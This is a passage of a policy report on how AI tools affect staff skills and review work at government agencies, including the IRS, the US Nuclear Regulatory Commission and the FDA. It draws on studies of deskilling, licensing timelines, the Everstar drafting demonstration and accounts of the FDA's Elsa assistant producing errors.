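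The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without the tool, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because this was an observational study, something else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss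 among clinicians only in this study.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end, a difference that could easily be chance.

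Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial also does not rule out a real decline, because its margin of error includes a drop to roughly 23%.

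These results are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect experienced staff to lose their skills permanently. But officials who have an AI tool will usually keep using it, so they will be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The Polish result also complicates measuring how much a tool helps. Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4% since the tool arrived, and using the tool only brings it back to 28.4%. A trial that alternated between days with and without the tool would show a six-point improvement, even though patients were no better off than before the tool arrived. The crossover design used in Colorado could have the same flaw if it ran long enough, so an agency should measure its baseline before staff get the tool and keep that figure.

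### Learning a task with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The group with AI was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

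Anthropic, which published the results, sells AI models to programmers, so it had no commercial reason to want this finding. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would shrink or grow over a year at work.

How people used the assistant mattered a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
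| Asked questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the work, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

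Other research suggests the same thing but has a similar weakness. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when access cost less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. They may have asked because they found the puzzles harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. The study links a pattern in their practice records to AI use. That pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. This is consistent with the idea that some people use AI to support their practice while others use it to avoid practising, and that a test without AI can distinguish the two groups.

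There is very little evidence about how AI affects civil servants' skills. The closest example is the Brazilian disciplinary office that Gomes managed, where health staff drafted legal documents with chatbots. The office recorded how quickly cases moved, but not whether staff could now draft the same documents without them. Staff may have learned some law, or the office may have come to depend on free chatbots, and processing times can't distinguish between the two.

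Most agencies will have trouble telling whether staff who use AI are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show how people apply skills they already have, but not whether they are acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

### When weaker staff catch up

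AI tools can also make up for a lack of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less experienced or less skilled workers tended to benefit most. In Colorado, the tool closed the gap between two weaker adjudicators and their colleagues. In Norway, inexperienced doctors using AI found polyps in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%.

AI doesn't always help less experienced staff more than experts. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, AI raised experts' adenoma detection rate from 47.3% to 59.9% but did not significantly raise that of less experienced doctors.

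Staff can also do better work with a tool without learning from it. After the inexperienced Norwegians stopped using the AI, their detection rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from their rate before they had it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study that compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data analysis with it but not after it was taken away. A claimant benefits when an adjudicator asks better questions, even if the adjudicator has learned nothing. The lack of learning is a problem for the agency only if it also expects the adjudicator to notice when the tool is wrong.

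A tool can be designed to teach. For example, it could have the adjudicator list the documents she thinks matter before it shows its own list, and then explain any differences. The accounting firm's experience suggests that an optional explanation button will not be enough.

### A saving that wears off

Suppose reviewers in the invented office catch 80% of wrong drafts in the first year and one percentage point fewer each year after that. Each lost point adds 1.16 minutes per case.

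| Year | Errors caught | Net gain per case | Hours saved that year | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 minutes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 79% | 1.2 minutes | 1,033 | 3,033 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.1 minutes | 67 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 77% | −1.1 minutes | −900 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 76% | −2.2 minutes | −1,867 | 333 |
| 6 | 75% | −3.4 minutes | −2,833 | −2,500 |

By the sixth year the office has lost everything it gained, though its time sheets would show a slight improvement throughout. It might also have cut staff in the second year because of the early results.

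The office would then find it hard to stop using the tool. If it tested its staff without the tool in the sixth year, they would probably be slower and less accurate than they once were, so the tool would look more valuable than before.

Better models could prevent much of this loss in routine work. If only 1% of drafts were wrong instead of 10%, each lost percentage point would add about 0.12 minutes per case, and even a large decline in skill would matter little. Some skills, such as formatting letters, also become obsolete, and there is no point in paying adjudicators to practise them. In safety-relevant work, an agency can't count on better models to make up for weaker reviewers.

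### What practice costs

The simplest countermeasure is to have staff decide some cases without the tool. If the invented office did this for one claim in 20, each of its roughly 23 adjudicators would handle about two unaided claims a week. This would add 700 hours of handling time a year but save 500 hours of later work, because unaided officials let through fewer errors in this example. Governance would still take 2,000 hours, because the office would keep using the tool for its other claims, so the net increase would be 200 hours. On the remaining 47,500 claims, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves about 920 hours a year. The practice would therefore make up the extra 200 hours if it kept the catch rate about 0.22 points higher than it would otherwise be. If the office picked the unaided claims at random, it would also get an up-to-date measure of how well its staff work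 without the tool.

Staff who are told to handle some cases without AI may use it anyway. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. An agency would probably have to switch the tool off for those cases and give staff enough time that they aren't tempted to use another one.

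New staff could learn the job before they get the tool. A recruit who worked unaided for six months at the office's average speed would decide about 800 claims instead of 1,100, a loss of roughly 224 hours of capacity. Recruits are slower than average, so the actual loss would be larger. It still seems worth accepting, since the evidence of harm is strongest for people who are learning. A course on using AI, like the one in Brazil, teaches a different skill and can't replace unaided practice.

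Rotation adds less work if the office already audits its decisions. If all the adjudicators shared the 1,490 hours of yearly audits instead of leaving them to a separate team, each would spend about 65 hours a year deciding claims from the original documents. Rotation also spreads knowledge of the rules, so the office doesn't depend on one expert who may leave.

Pilots practise flying by hand and rehearse emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Casework could be simulated cheaply, using old files with known outcomes. If each of the 23 adjudicators worked through six practice files a year, at an hour each, it would take 138 hours a year. Some files could include a misleading summary. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because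 they would stop trusting it. That is a reason to use practice files for training, and to plant errors in live drafts only as often as the office needs to measure its catch rate.

Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. People trained only to follow instructions will struggle when the instructions don't fit. For an adjudicator, this means learning why a rule exists as well as what it requires. This is the hardest knowledge to replace when experienced people leave, as many have at the US nuclear and drug regulators.

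### Losing the AI specialists

Agencies also need people who can build, test and monitor the tools. The 63 AI workers who left the US tax agency, the IRS, came from one research unit, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They made up about 10% of the unit's staff in January 2025, and some spent only part of their time on AI. They retired, resigned, lost their jobs while on probation or went on long-term leave between January and May 2025. The agency later rehired some of the probationary staff but moved many of them to other work.

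The damage went well beyond that unit. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors, and stopped checking the quality of entries in the agency's AI inventory. A separate technology team lost half its staff and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. The agency had trouble answering some of other officials' questions about AI contracts because the people who knew the details had left. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the agency lost about 40% of its IT staff in a year, and that the federal government pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees.

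The IRS still planned to use more AI, but it had not worked out which skills it lacked or how to replace them. Because of a hiring freeze, it had to rely on training its existing staff, and GAO expects this training to close only some of the gaps.

Cuts to ordinary casework staff can weaken the tools too. One official told GAO that their agency might stop using a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because the agency might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for training the next model, so the agency may find it harder to update its models when tax law changes.

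## Has AI made nuclear licensing faster without weakening it?

Like the tax agency, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has lost many experienced staff while adopting AI, but it reports far better results. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported in June that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, credits AI with shorter review timelines. A saving of months would be far larger than any measured in benefit or asylum work. The NRC's reviews have become shorter, but there is little evidence so far that AI is the main reason.

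### From application to licence

An application to build a reactor can run to thousands of pages. The main part is a safety analysis, in which the company describes what could go wrong, from a stuck valve to an earthquake, and explains why the reactor would still contain its radioactive material. The NRC reviews the project's environmental effects separately, usually while it reviews the safety analysis.

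Staff begin with an acceptance review, in which they check whether the application is complete enough to examine. If it is, the agency sets a schedule and estimates the staff hours it will need. Specialists in fields such as fuel, structures and control systems then compare each chapter with the regulations. If something is missing or unconvincing, they can send the company a formal request for additional information and wait for a written answer. They can also hold an audit, in which they read the company's supporting calculations and question its engineers directly, and can resolve in an afternoon what might otherwise take a round of letters.

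The staff write a safety evaluation explaining what they examined and why they think the design meets the rules. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also advises the NRC before it decides. Many companies apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. The second review may therefore catch a mistake missed in the first, although the company may already have built the affected part.

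### What reviewers use AI for

The NRC launched its first internal generative AI tool, SimplifAI, in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the tool runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions from NRC documents instead of the open web. Its designers built in background on the agency's mission and principles, so staff don't have to include it in every question. Using the tool is optional. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look for precedents and compare documents, according to the NRC's web page *Licensing Efficiencies* (last updated December 2025).

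The same page mentions a pilot in which staff use the internal tool to review an application for a new enrichment plant, which would raise the share of fissile uranium in material for reactor fuel. The NRC hopes the tool will make the review more efficient but gives no figure for hours saved. Because the pilot covers only one application, it provides no comparison unless the agency has some staff review similar chapters without the tool.

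The agency plans to expand its use of AI. *NRC’s AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) schedules a tool for acceptance reviews and a pilot of AI agents for 2026. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists licence renewals, repeat reviews of similar reactor designs, and power uprates, which let an existing reactor run at higher output. The plan sets no performance indicators yet, though the agency promises them for each goal. In March 2026 Sall told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots. Three months later she credited AI with faster reviews, but a reactor review takes far longer than three months.

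### Reviews were already finishing early

The NRC publishes the planned and actual lengths of its recent safety reviews. Five of the completed ones concern applications for new reactors:

| Reactor | Planned | Actual | Staff resources below estimate | Review finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 months | 18 months | 6% | 2023 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months | 43% | 2024 |
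| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months | 13% | 2024 |
| NuScale US460 | 24 months | 22 months | 8% | May 2025 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 months | 18 months | 11% | December 2025 |

The first four reviews finished ahead of schedule before SimplifAI existed. The TerraPower review, for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, took 18 months and finished nine months early, but staff had the tool for only about the last four months. An August 2025 version of the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* already listed that review as accelerated by six months, so most of the saving was in the schedule before the tool arrived. AI may have helped staff keep to the new date or gain the other three months, but it is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

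The TerraPower review took a third less time than planned but only 11% less staff effort. If both figures cover the same work, the agency used about a third more staff effort per month than planned. The time saved therefore looks more like the result of staff concentrating on one project than of an AI tool doing much of their reading.

Planned durations are also a poor baseline, because an agency can beat a generous estimate without working quickly. The NRC has begun to cut its estimates of time and resources by at least 15% when it accepts an application, so future reviews may beat their schedules by less even if they are just as quick.

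Several other changes could explain the shorter reviews. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to streamline licensing. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed it to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months, and the agency issued new milestone schedules the same day. Staff now draft parts of the safety evaluation early in the review and fill the gaps as answers arrive. For Hermes 2, they reused environmental information from Hermes 1, which probably explains some of the 43% saving. GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) found that the NRC had already set up dedicated teams to keep the same staff on an advanced reactor application throughout its review. NRC's *Efficiency in Action*, a poster for a March 2026 conference, lists AI as one of seven efficiency measures.

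Some of these changes speed up existing work, while others remove work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that the NRC was reducing review times without changing the diligence or substance of its evaluations. This seems plausible for better scheduling and earlier drafting, but less obvious for the advisory committee, which now concentrates only on novel and noteworthy issues. That may be a sensible use of experts' time, but it also means fewer people look at the parts everyone considers familiar.

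Comparisons over time are about to become even harder because the NRC has proposed rewriting its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal for the licensing rules, and *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (Patel, 2026) covers one for the environmental rules.

### How to isolate AI's share

The NRC reviews too few new reactors for a useful comparison of whole applications. But it also decides many smaller requests, such as changes to the licences of existing plants, and it already records staff time because it bills companies by the hour. It could randomly assign half of 200 similar requests to be reviewed with SimplifAI. If the hours per request had a standard deviation of half the average, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in hours. Comparing staff who use SimplifAI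 with those who don't would be less reliable, because use is voluntary.

The agency could also check quality by planting faults in copies of old applications, such as a temperature limit taken from a different reactor, and by having a second team redo a sample of the real requests. The trial would measure hours of work but not the months spent waiting for the company's answers.

The published durations can't show whether the faster reviews missed anything. Serious accidents are so rare that ten years without one would be weak evidence that a new way of reviewing designs was safe. Faults found during construction or at the operating-licence stage would give an earlier warning, if someone checks whether the first reviewers should have caught them.

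### A 208-page chapter in a day

Companies that apply for licences have produced a more striking result. In March the Department of Energy (2026), which promotes nuclear power and authorises its own test reactors, announced a demonstration with the AI company Everstar, Microsoft and two national laboratories. Everstar's tool, Gordian, took a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, and turned it into a chapter of an NRC licence application. It generated the 208-page chapter in about a day. The department says a team would normally need four to six weeks.

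According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool searched safety documents written by experts, federal regulations and the NRC's public document database, then drafted text with citations to them. Experts had written instructions for each step, which specified what each section must contain and limited the tool to material it could cite. The expert who reviewed the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0" document, roughly a first complete draft. The tool also flagged missing and inconsistent information in its sources, which could save a company several rounds of questions from the NRC.

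Neither account includes the time the expert spent checking the chapter or the number of mistakes in it. Suppose a team of three would have spent five weeks, or 600 hours, writing it, and an expert needed half an hour per page to trace the claims to their sources. Checking would take 104 hours, so the tool would still save more than 80% of the labour before corrections. Drafting looks like a very good use of AI on those assumptions, but the comparison leaves out the years of design, testing and calculation behind the existing safety analysis that the tool was rewriting.

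The department's announcement praised the chapter's quality, rigour and depth. Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed refinement in distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges, a weakness the announcement had left out. A safety limit is a boundary the reactor must not cross, because beyond it the barriers that contain radioactive material may fail. The operating range is the band in which the plant normally runs, well inside that boundary.

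In an invented example, the coolant in a gas-cooled reactor normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C. The reactor shuts down automatically at 790°C, and its safety limit is 850°C. If the draft gives 850°C as the top of the operating range, someone may raise the shutdown setting to fit, and operators could then run the reactor at 840°C, where a small disturbance would take it past the safety limit. Giving 750°C as the safety limit would be less dangerous, but ordinary fluctuations would then put the plant in breach of its licence.

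Either mistake would pass a simple reference check, because both temperatures appear in the source. A wrong operating range can also invalidate chapters that are otherwise correct, because engineers use the plant's normal operating conditions to calculate how an accident would unfold.

### Argonne's projection

The largest estimates of AI's benefits come from models of how licensing might work. Argonne National Laboratory, which took part in the Everstar demonstration, estimates that AI could cut the time licensing takes by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) presented the estimate in May, drawing on an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from the files of advanced reactor applications. The dealings between the NRC and the companies were mainly exchanges of information, and 95% of the interactions raised no issue that blocked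 the review. Dave proposes that AI agents act as intermediaries and settle the exchanges that don't block a review.

Dave's slides list 15 months and $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for the reactor company NuScale around 2020. Those figures amount to cuts of 82% in time and 94% in cost, so the 65% and 77% cuts must be measured from a different baseline. A 65% cut to 15 months implies a starting point of about 43 months, close to the three and a half years the NRC spent reviewing NuScale's first design.

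The NRC can be sure that a question was harmless only after it has the answer, even if many of these exchanges seem to take too long. For example, a request for a weld's test results looks routine until the company finds that nobody tested the weld. Out of 1,000 exchanges, 50 would involve a blocking issue. Even if the agents recognised 90% of those and passed them to a person, they would treat the other five as routine, and those five could matter more than all the time saved on the rest.

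Other projections have similar limits. The energy department cites a study that found AI could cut drafting time and review cycles by up to 50%. *AI For Permitting*, a presentation by Lacich, puts the saving at 25% to 75% of the cost of compiling new permitting documents, but Lacich works for Microsoft, which sells the technology. The presentation's slides on Idaho National Laboratory's work are more useful. They call for strict verification, with experts asking the questions a regulator would ask, and for measuring the tools' error rates, which would help settle the argument more than another estimate of the savings.

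### Should the government ban AI from nuclear permitting?

In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, calls for a federal ban on generative AI in the process. It cites research showing that language models give inaccurate answers, invent facts and overgeneralise scientific findings. It argues that even a tiny error could compromise a safety threshold and expose people to radiation.

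Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make AI Now's case more fully in *Fission for Algorithms*. They argue that people who call licensing a paperwork bottleneck misunderstand what the paperwork is for. A company writes a safety analysis so that the people responsible for the plant understand its risks and can control them. Engineers weigh one design against another as they write, and an AI-generated document skips that reasoning even if every sentence is correct. They also warn that commercial models have security weaknesses and that giving them sensitive nuclear data could help other states or groups build weapons. They add that politically imposed deadlines pressure regulators to abandon careful habits, and compare this with the erosion of safety practice before the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

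The argument about accuracy is the weakest part of this case. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. People also make mistakes in applications, which is one reason the NRC asks so many questions. Nuclear plants have several independent barriers against an accident, so the claim that any small drafting error could lead to disaster is exaggerated. The argument about understanding is much stronger because it still applies as models improve. A more accurate tool could even make the problem worse by giving engineers less reason to work through the analysis themselves.

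The energy department described its approach to the Everstar demonstration as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". NRC's *How We Are Using AI* states that the agency does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation. These statements were not direct replies to AI Now, and they do not fully answer its objection. Experts can validate a chapter only if they understand the design well enough to notice errors, and they may have gained that understanding by writing earlier chapters themselves. Automation bias also makes validation harder.

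A complete ban still seems too broad. It would stop a reviewer from using AI to find a relevant decision from 1987, and a company from using it to discover that two chapters give different pressures for the same pipe. The NRC could instead target the main danger by requiring a named engineer at the company to explain and defend each safety limit without AI, and it could keep sensitive data out of commercial systems. The explanations would take up some of the time AI had saved, but the engineer should be able to give them anyway.

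Regulators elsewhere have not banned AI either. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They base the scrutiny an AI system needs on the consequences of its failure and on how much it does without human involvement. The principles mainly cover systems that nuclear companies use, so they offer no evidence on whether AI speeds up a regulator's own reviews. But the same test would work well for licensing, where a search for precedents needs much less scrutiny than a table of safety limits. Guerra and Khlaaf describe a project in which Lloyd's Register, a British ship-safety organisation, uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft to draft permitting documents for nuclear technology at sea.

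### Five hundred fewer staff

The promise that experts will validate the work depends on the NRC having enough experts. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. It had somewhat under 3,000 employees at the start, so it lost roughly one in six. Those who remain would each have to do about 20% more to complete the same work, and the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

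Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and subject experts, and had added only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). At the same hearing, senators questioned how the NRC was managing the risks of faster reviews. FedScoop (2026) reports that the chairman, Ho Nieh, promised "no rubber-stamping", but he was discussing a rule about using other departments' data, not the use of AI.

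Some of this was deliberate, because Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to reorganise and reduce staffing. Seth Cohen, the energy department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, nevertheless predicted that the agency would almost certainly grow (Washington Examiner, *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*), but it hadn't by June 2026. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses. GAO found that in two years the agency had used only the bonus power, paying 18 people a total of $335,000. The NRC has also repeatedly delayed a planning tool that should show which skills it lacks.

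In its list of AI uses, the NRC says it expects SimplifAI to capture institutional knowledge and reduce the risks of staff leaving. The tool can probably help a new reviewer find how colleagues handled a similar question ten years ago. But it answers from documents, so it can't supply what nobody wrote down, such as why an experienced reviewer distrusted a certain kind of calculation. Interviewing experts before they retire would preserve some of this knowledge and give the tool better material. In an interview with MeriTalk, Sall also called for clearly documented processes before agencies move to the next phase of AI.

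The same tool can supplement expert review or replace it, depending on how much staff time remains. If two specialists still read a chapter and use AI to search for precedents, the review may be better than before. If one has retired and the other relies on the tool's comparison of documents, AI has replaced an expert, regardless of the agency's policy. The NRC's current table gives only a single combined percentage below the estimate. To show which is happening, the NRC could publish the number of specialist hours behind each safety evaluation and how many people independently read each chapter.

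### When both sides use AI

AI-assisted reviewers will probably be reading AI-written applications quite soon. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors could have adopted AI in their operations this year and that most did. The energy department's team also plans an AI agent that would check AI-generated licence documents against NRC guidance before a company submits them.

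This could mean that companies submit fewer incomplete applications and NRC staff spend less time asking for missing pages. But a company can run such a check repeatedly, changing the draft until it passes. If the NRC then uses a similar tool for its acceptance review, the draft will almost certainly pass again, so the result will give reviewers very little new information. The agency could reduce this problem by using a different model and keeping some of its checks private.

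Applicants and reviewers may also rely on the same sources. Gordian searched the NRC's public document database, and SimplifAI answers from the agency's documents. If both retrieve a precedent that no longer applies, the application and the review will contain the same error. By making drafting easier, AI could also lengthen applications, as it has court submissions, which would give reviewers another reason to rely on summaries.

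The best protection is evidence that doesn't come from the company's documents. NRC engineers can run their own computer models of an accident, which may expose a dangerous temperature limit even if the documents are convincing. In an audit, they can ask the company's engineers to explain the figures without help from an AI tool. If nobody at the company can explain why the limit is 850°C, the reviewers have found a serious problem, even if the number is right.

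## What has AI changed in the review of drugs and medical devices?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted AI on a much larger scale than the nuclear regulator. Most of its staff use an assistant called Elsa, which can now search the agency's records, and since April 2026 AI has helped pick sites for shorter inspections. These tools have changed how reviewers find and summarise evidence. The FDA has made striking claims about the time they save, but its announcements include no data on whether reviews have become faster or better.

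### From uploads to the agency's own data

The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for reading, writing and summarising text, in June 2025. At the launch, the FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, which are the plans for drug trials. Elsa could also summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the first version ran on Anthropic's Claude and had no public data from after April 2024. When staff asked who led the FDA, Elsa named a former commissioner.

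In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents, which it said could help with tasks including pre-market reviews, checks on reviews, inspections and safety monitoring (FDA, 2025). Staff could choose whether to use them, and a two-month competition encouraged people to build their own. The quality controls "remain murky", according to *FDA in Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

The biggest technical change came in May 2026 with Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a data platform that combined more than 40 systems for applications and other submissions. Reviewers had previously uploaded documents to each chat, but the FDA began connecting Elsa to HALO so that they could query the agency's records directly. By then the FDA had also replaced Claude with Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), a news article in a medical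 journal.

Athni gives the example of a new surgical implant. Its reviewer may need the company's trial results, earlier decisions on similar devices and reports of malfunctions, which used to be kept in different systems. When the reviewer uploaded the documents herself, she knew which ones Elsa was using and only had to check whether it had read them properly. Now that Elsa finds the documents, she also has to check whether it found the right ones.

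Suppose 40 malfunction reports are relevant to the implant and Elsa finds 36. It could summarise all 36 accurately and cite each one, but nothing in the summary would show that four were missing. If those four describe an overheating battery, the summary is dangerously misleading. Elsa might also retrieve an outdated version of a trial report, or one about a device with a similar name. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) reports that FDA officials have described HALO's data as "compartmentalized and segmented by center". That is sensible for security, but a reviewer of an implant that releases a drug needs to know whether the search included the drug centre's files.

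People also miss documents when they search by hand. Elsa 4.0 can turn scanned pages into searchable text, so it may well find old reports that a reviewer would never have found. The FDA could measure this by having staff search manually for a sample of questions and comparing their results with Elsa's.

The FDA says its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would remove much of the benefit of using AI. If an answer draws on 300 documents and each takes ten minutes to check, verifying the inputs takes 50 hours. Reviewers will have to be selective, so the agency needs a rule about what they must always trace to the source, such as every figure on deaths and serious side effects.

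### Three days or six minutes

Before Elsa's launch, the FDA ran a small pilot of AI tools with scientific reviewers. The FDA quoted a deputy office director who said he could now do in minutes tasks that used to take three days. But its announcement gave no details of the pilot, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot* (2025). At the launch, then-commissioner Marty Makary said a reviewer had told him that work that once took two to three days now took six minutes.

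Assuming eight-hour days, that would be 160 to 240 times faster, which could be true of a single search or summary. But the FDA usually aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application, so saving three days once would free only about 1.4% of a reviewer's working days in that period. It would bring the decision forward only if that task was holding up the rest of the review.

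Makary later told CNN that most staff were using Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. These uses are helpful, but they fall well short of the revolution in drug approval he had promised.

Later figures mostly measured how many people used AI. In December 2025 the FDA said more than 70% of staff used Elsa, and in April 2026 the health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up approvals. Hogan Lovells also reports an official's claim that AI had made the handling of freedom-of-information requests about 85% more efficient, but this would not show that drug reviews had become faster. The claim might mean 85% less time per request, or 85% more requests in the same time, which would cut the time per request by only 46%.

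### What staff found when they checked

In July 2025 CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three said Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Another said the "heightened vigilance" it required wasted a lot of extra time, Futurism reports. Two said Elsa could not yet help with review work, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025).

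The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of the tool. But three of CNN's sources had found it helpful for work such as meeting notes, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*.

The most informative favourable account comes from a reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them and had it compare them with international standards, then checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. The reviewer didn't say how many answers there were or how long the checking took, so the error rate and net time saving are unknown.

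These accounts are fairly consistent, because a language model is more likely to invent a study when it answers from memory than when it is given the relevant document. The accounts all date from the summer of 2025, and the FDA has since changed the underlying model, so invented studies are probably much rarer now. The time reviewers spend checking for errors may not have fallen as much, because they have to check even when there are none.

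### The claim that Elsa "can't hallucinate"

In June 2025 Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa has to give citations when staff use it to work on documents. "It can't hallucinate," he said. He later narrowed the claim, according to *FDA* (2025), a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. He said Elsa couldn't hallucinate when staff used it with a document library and it had to cite the documents, but that without a library it could hallucinate like any other language model.

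Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a document may not support the sentence that cites it. The reviewer with the test reports used Elsa more or less as Walsh recommended and still found two mistakes.

Walsh also said that FDA work passes through several layers of review, so an unreviewed error was unlikely to leave the agency. The layers help only if reviewers at each one check the original evidence instead of relying on the same summary.

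### Choosing sites for one-day inspections

In its inspections, the FDA uses AI to sort sites by risk instead of summarising documents. In April 2026 the agency began a pilot of one-day visits to lower-risk sites, including food and drug manufacturers and places that run clinical trials. Makary described the sites as ones "that our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). The FDA (2026) lists product type, past inspection results and operational characteristics as selection criteria. But as of May it had not disclosed the tool, its data or its threshold for low risk, according to Richardson and Snow's *One Day at a Time* (2026).

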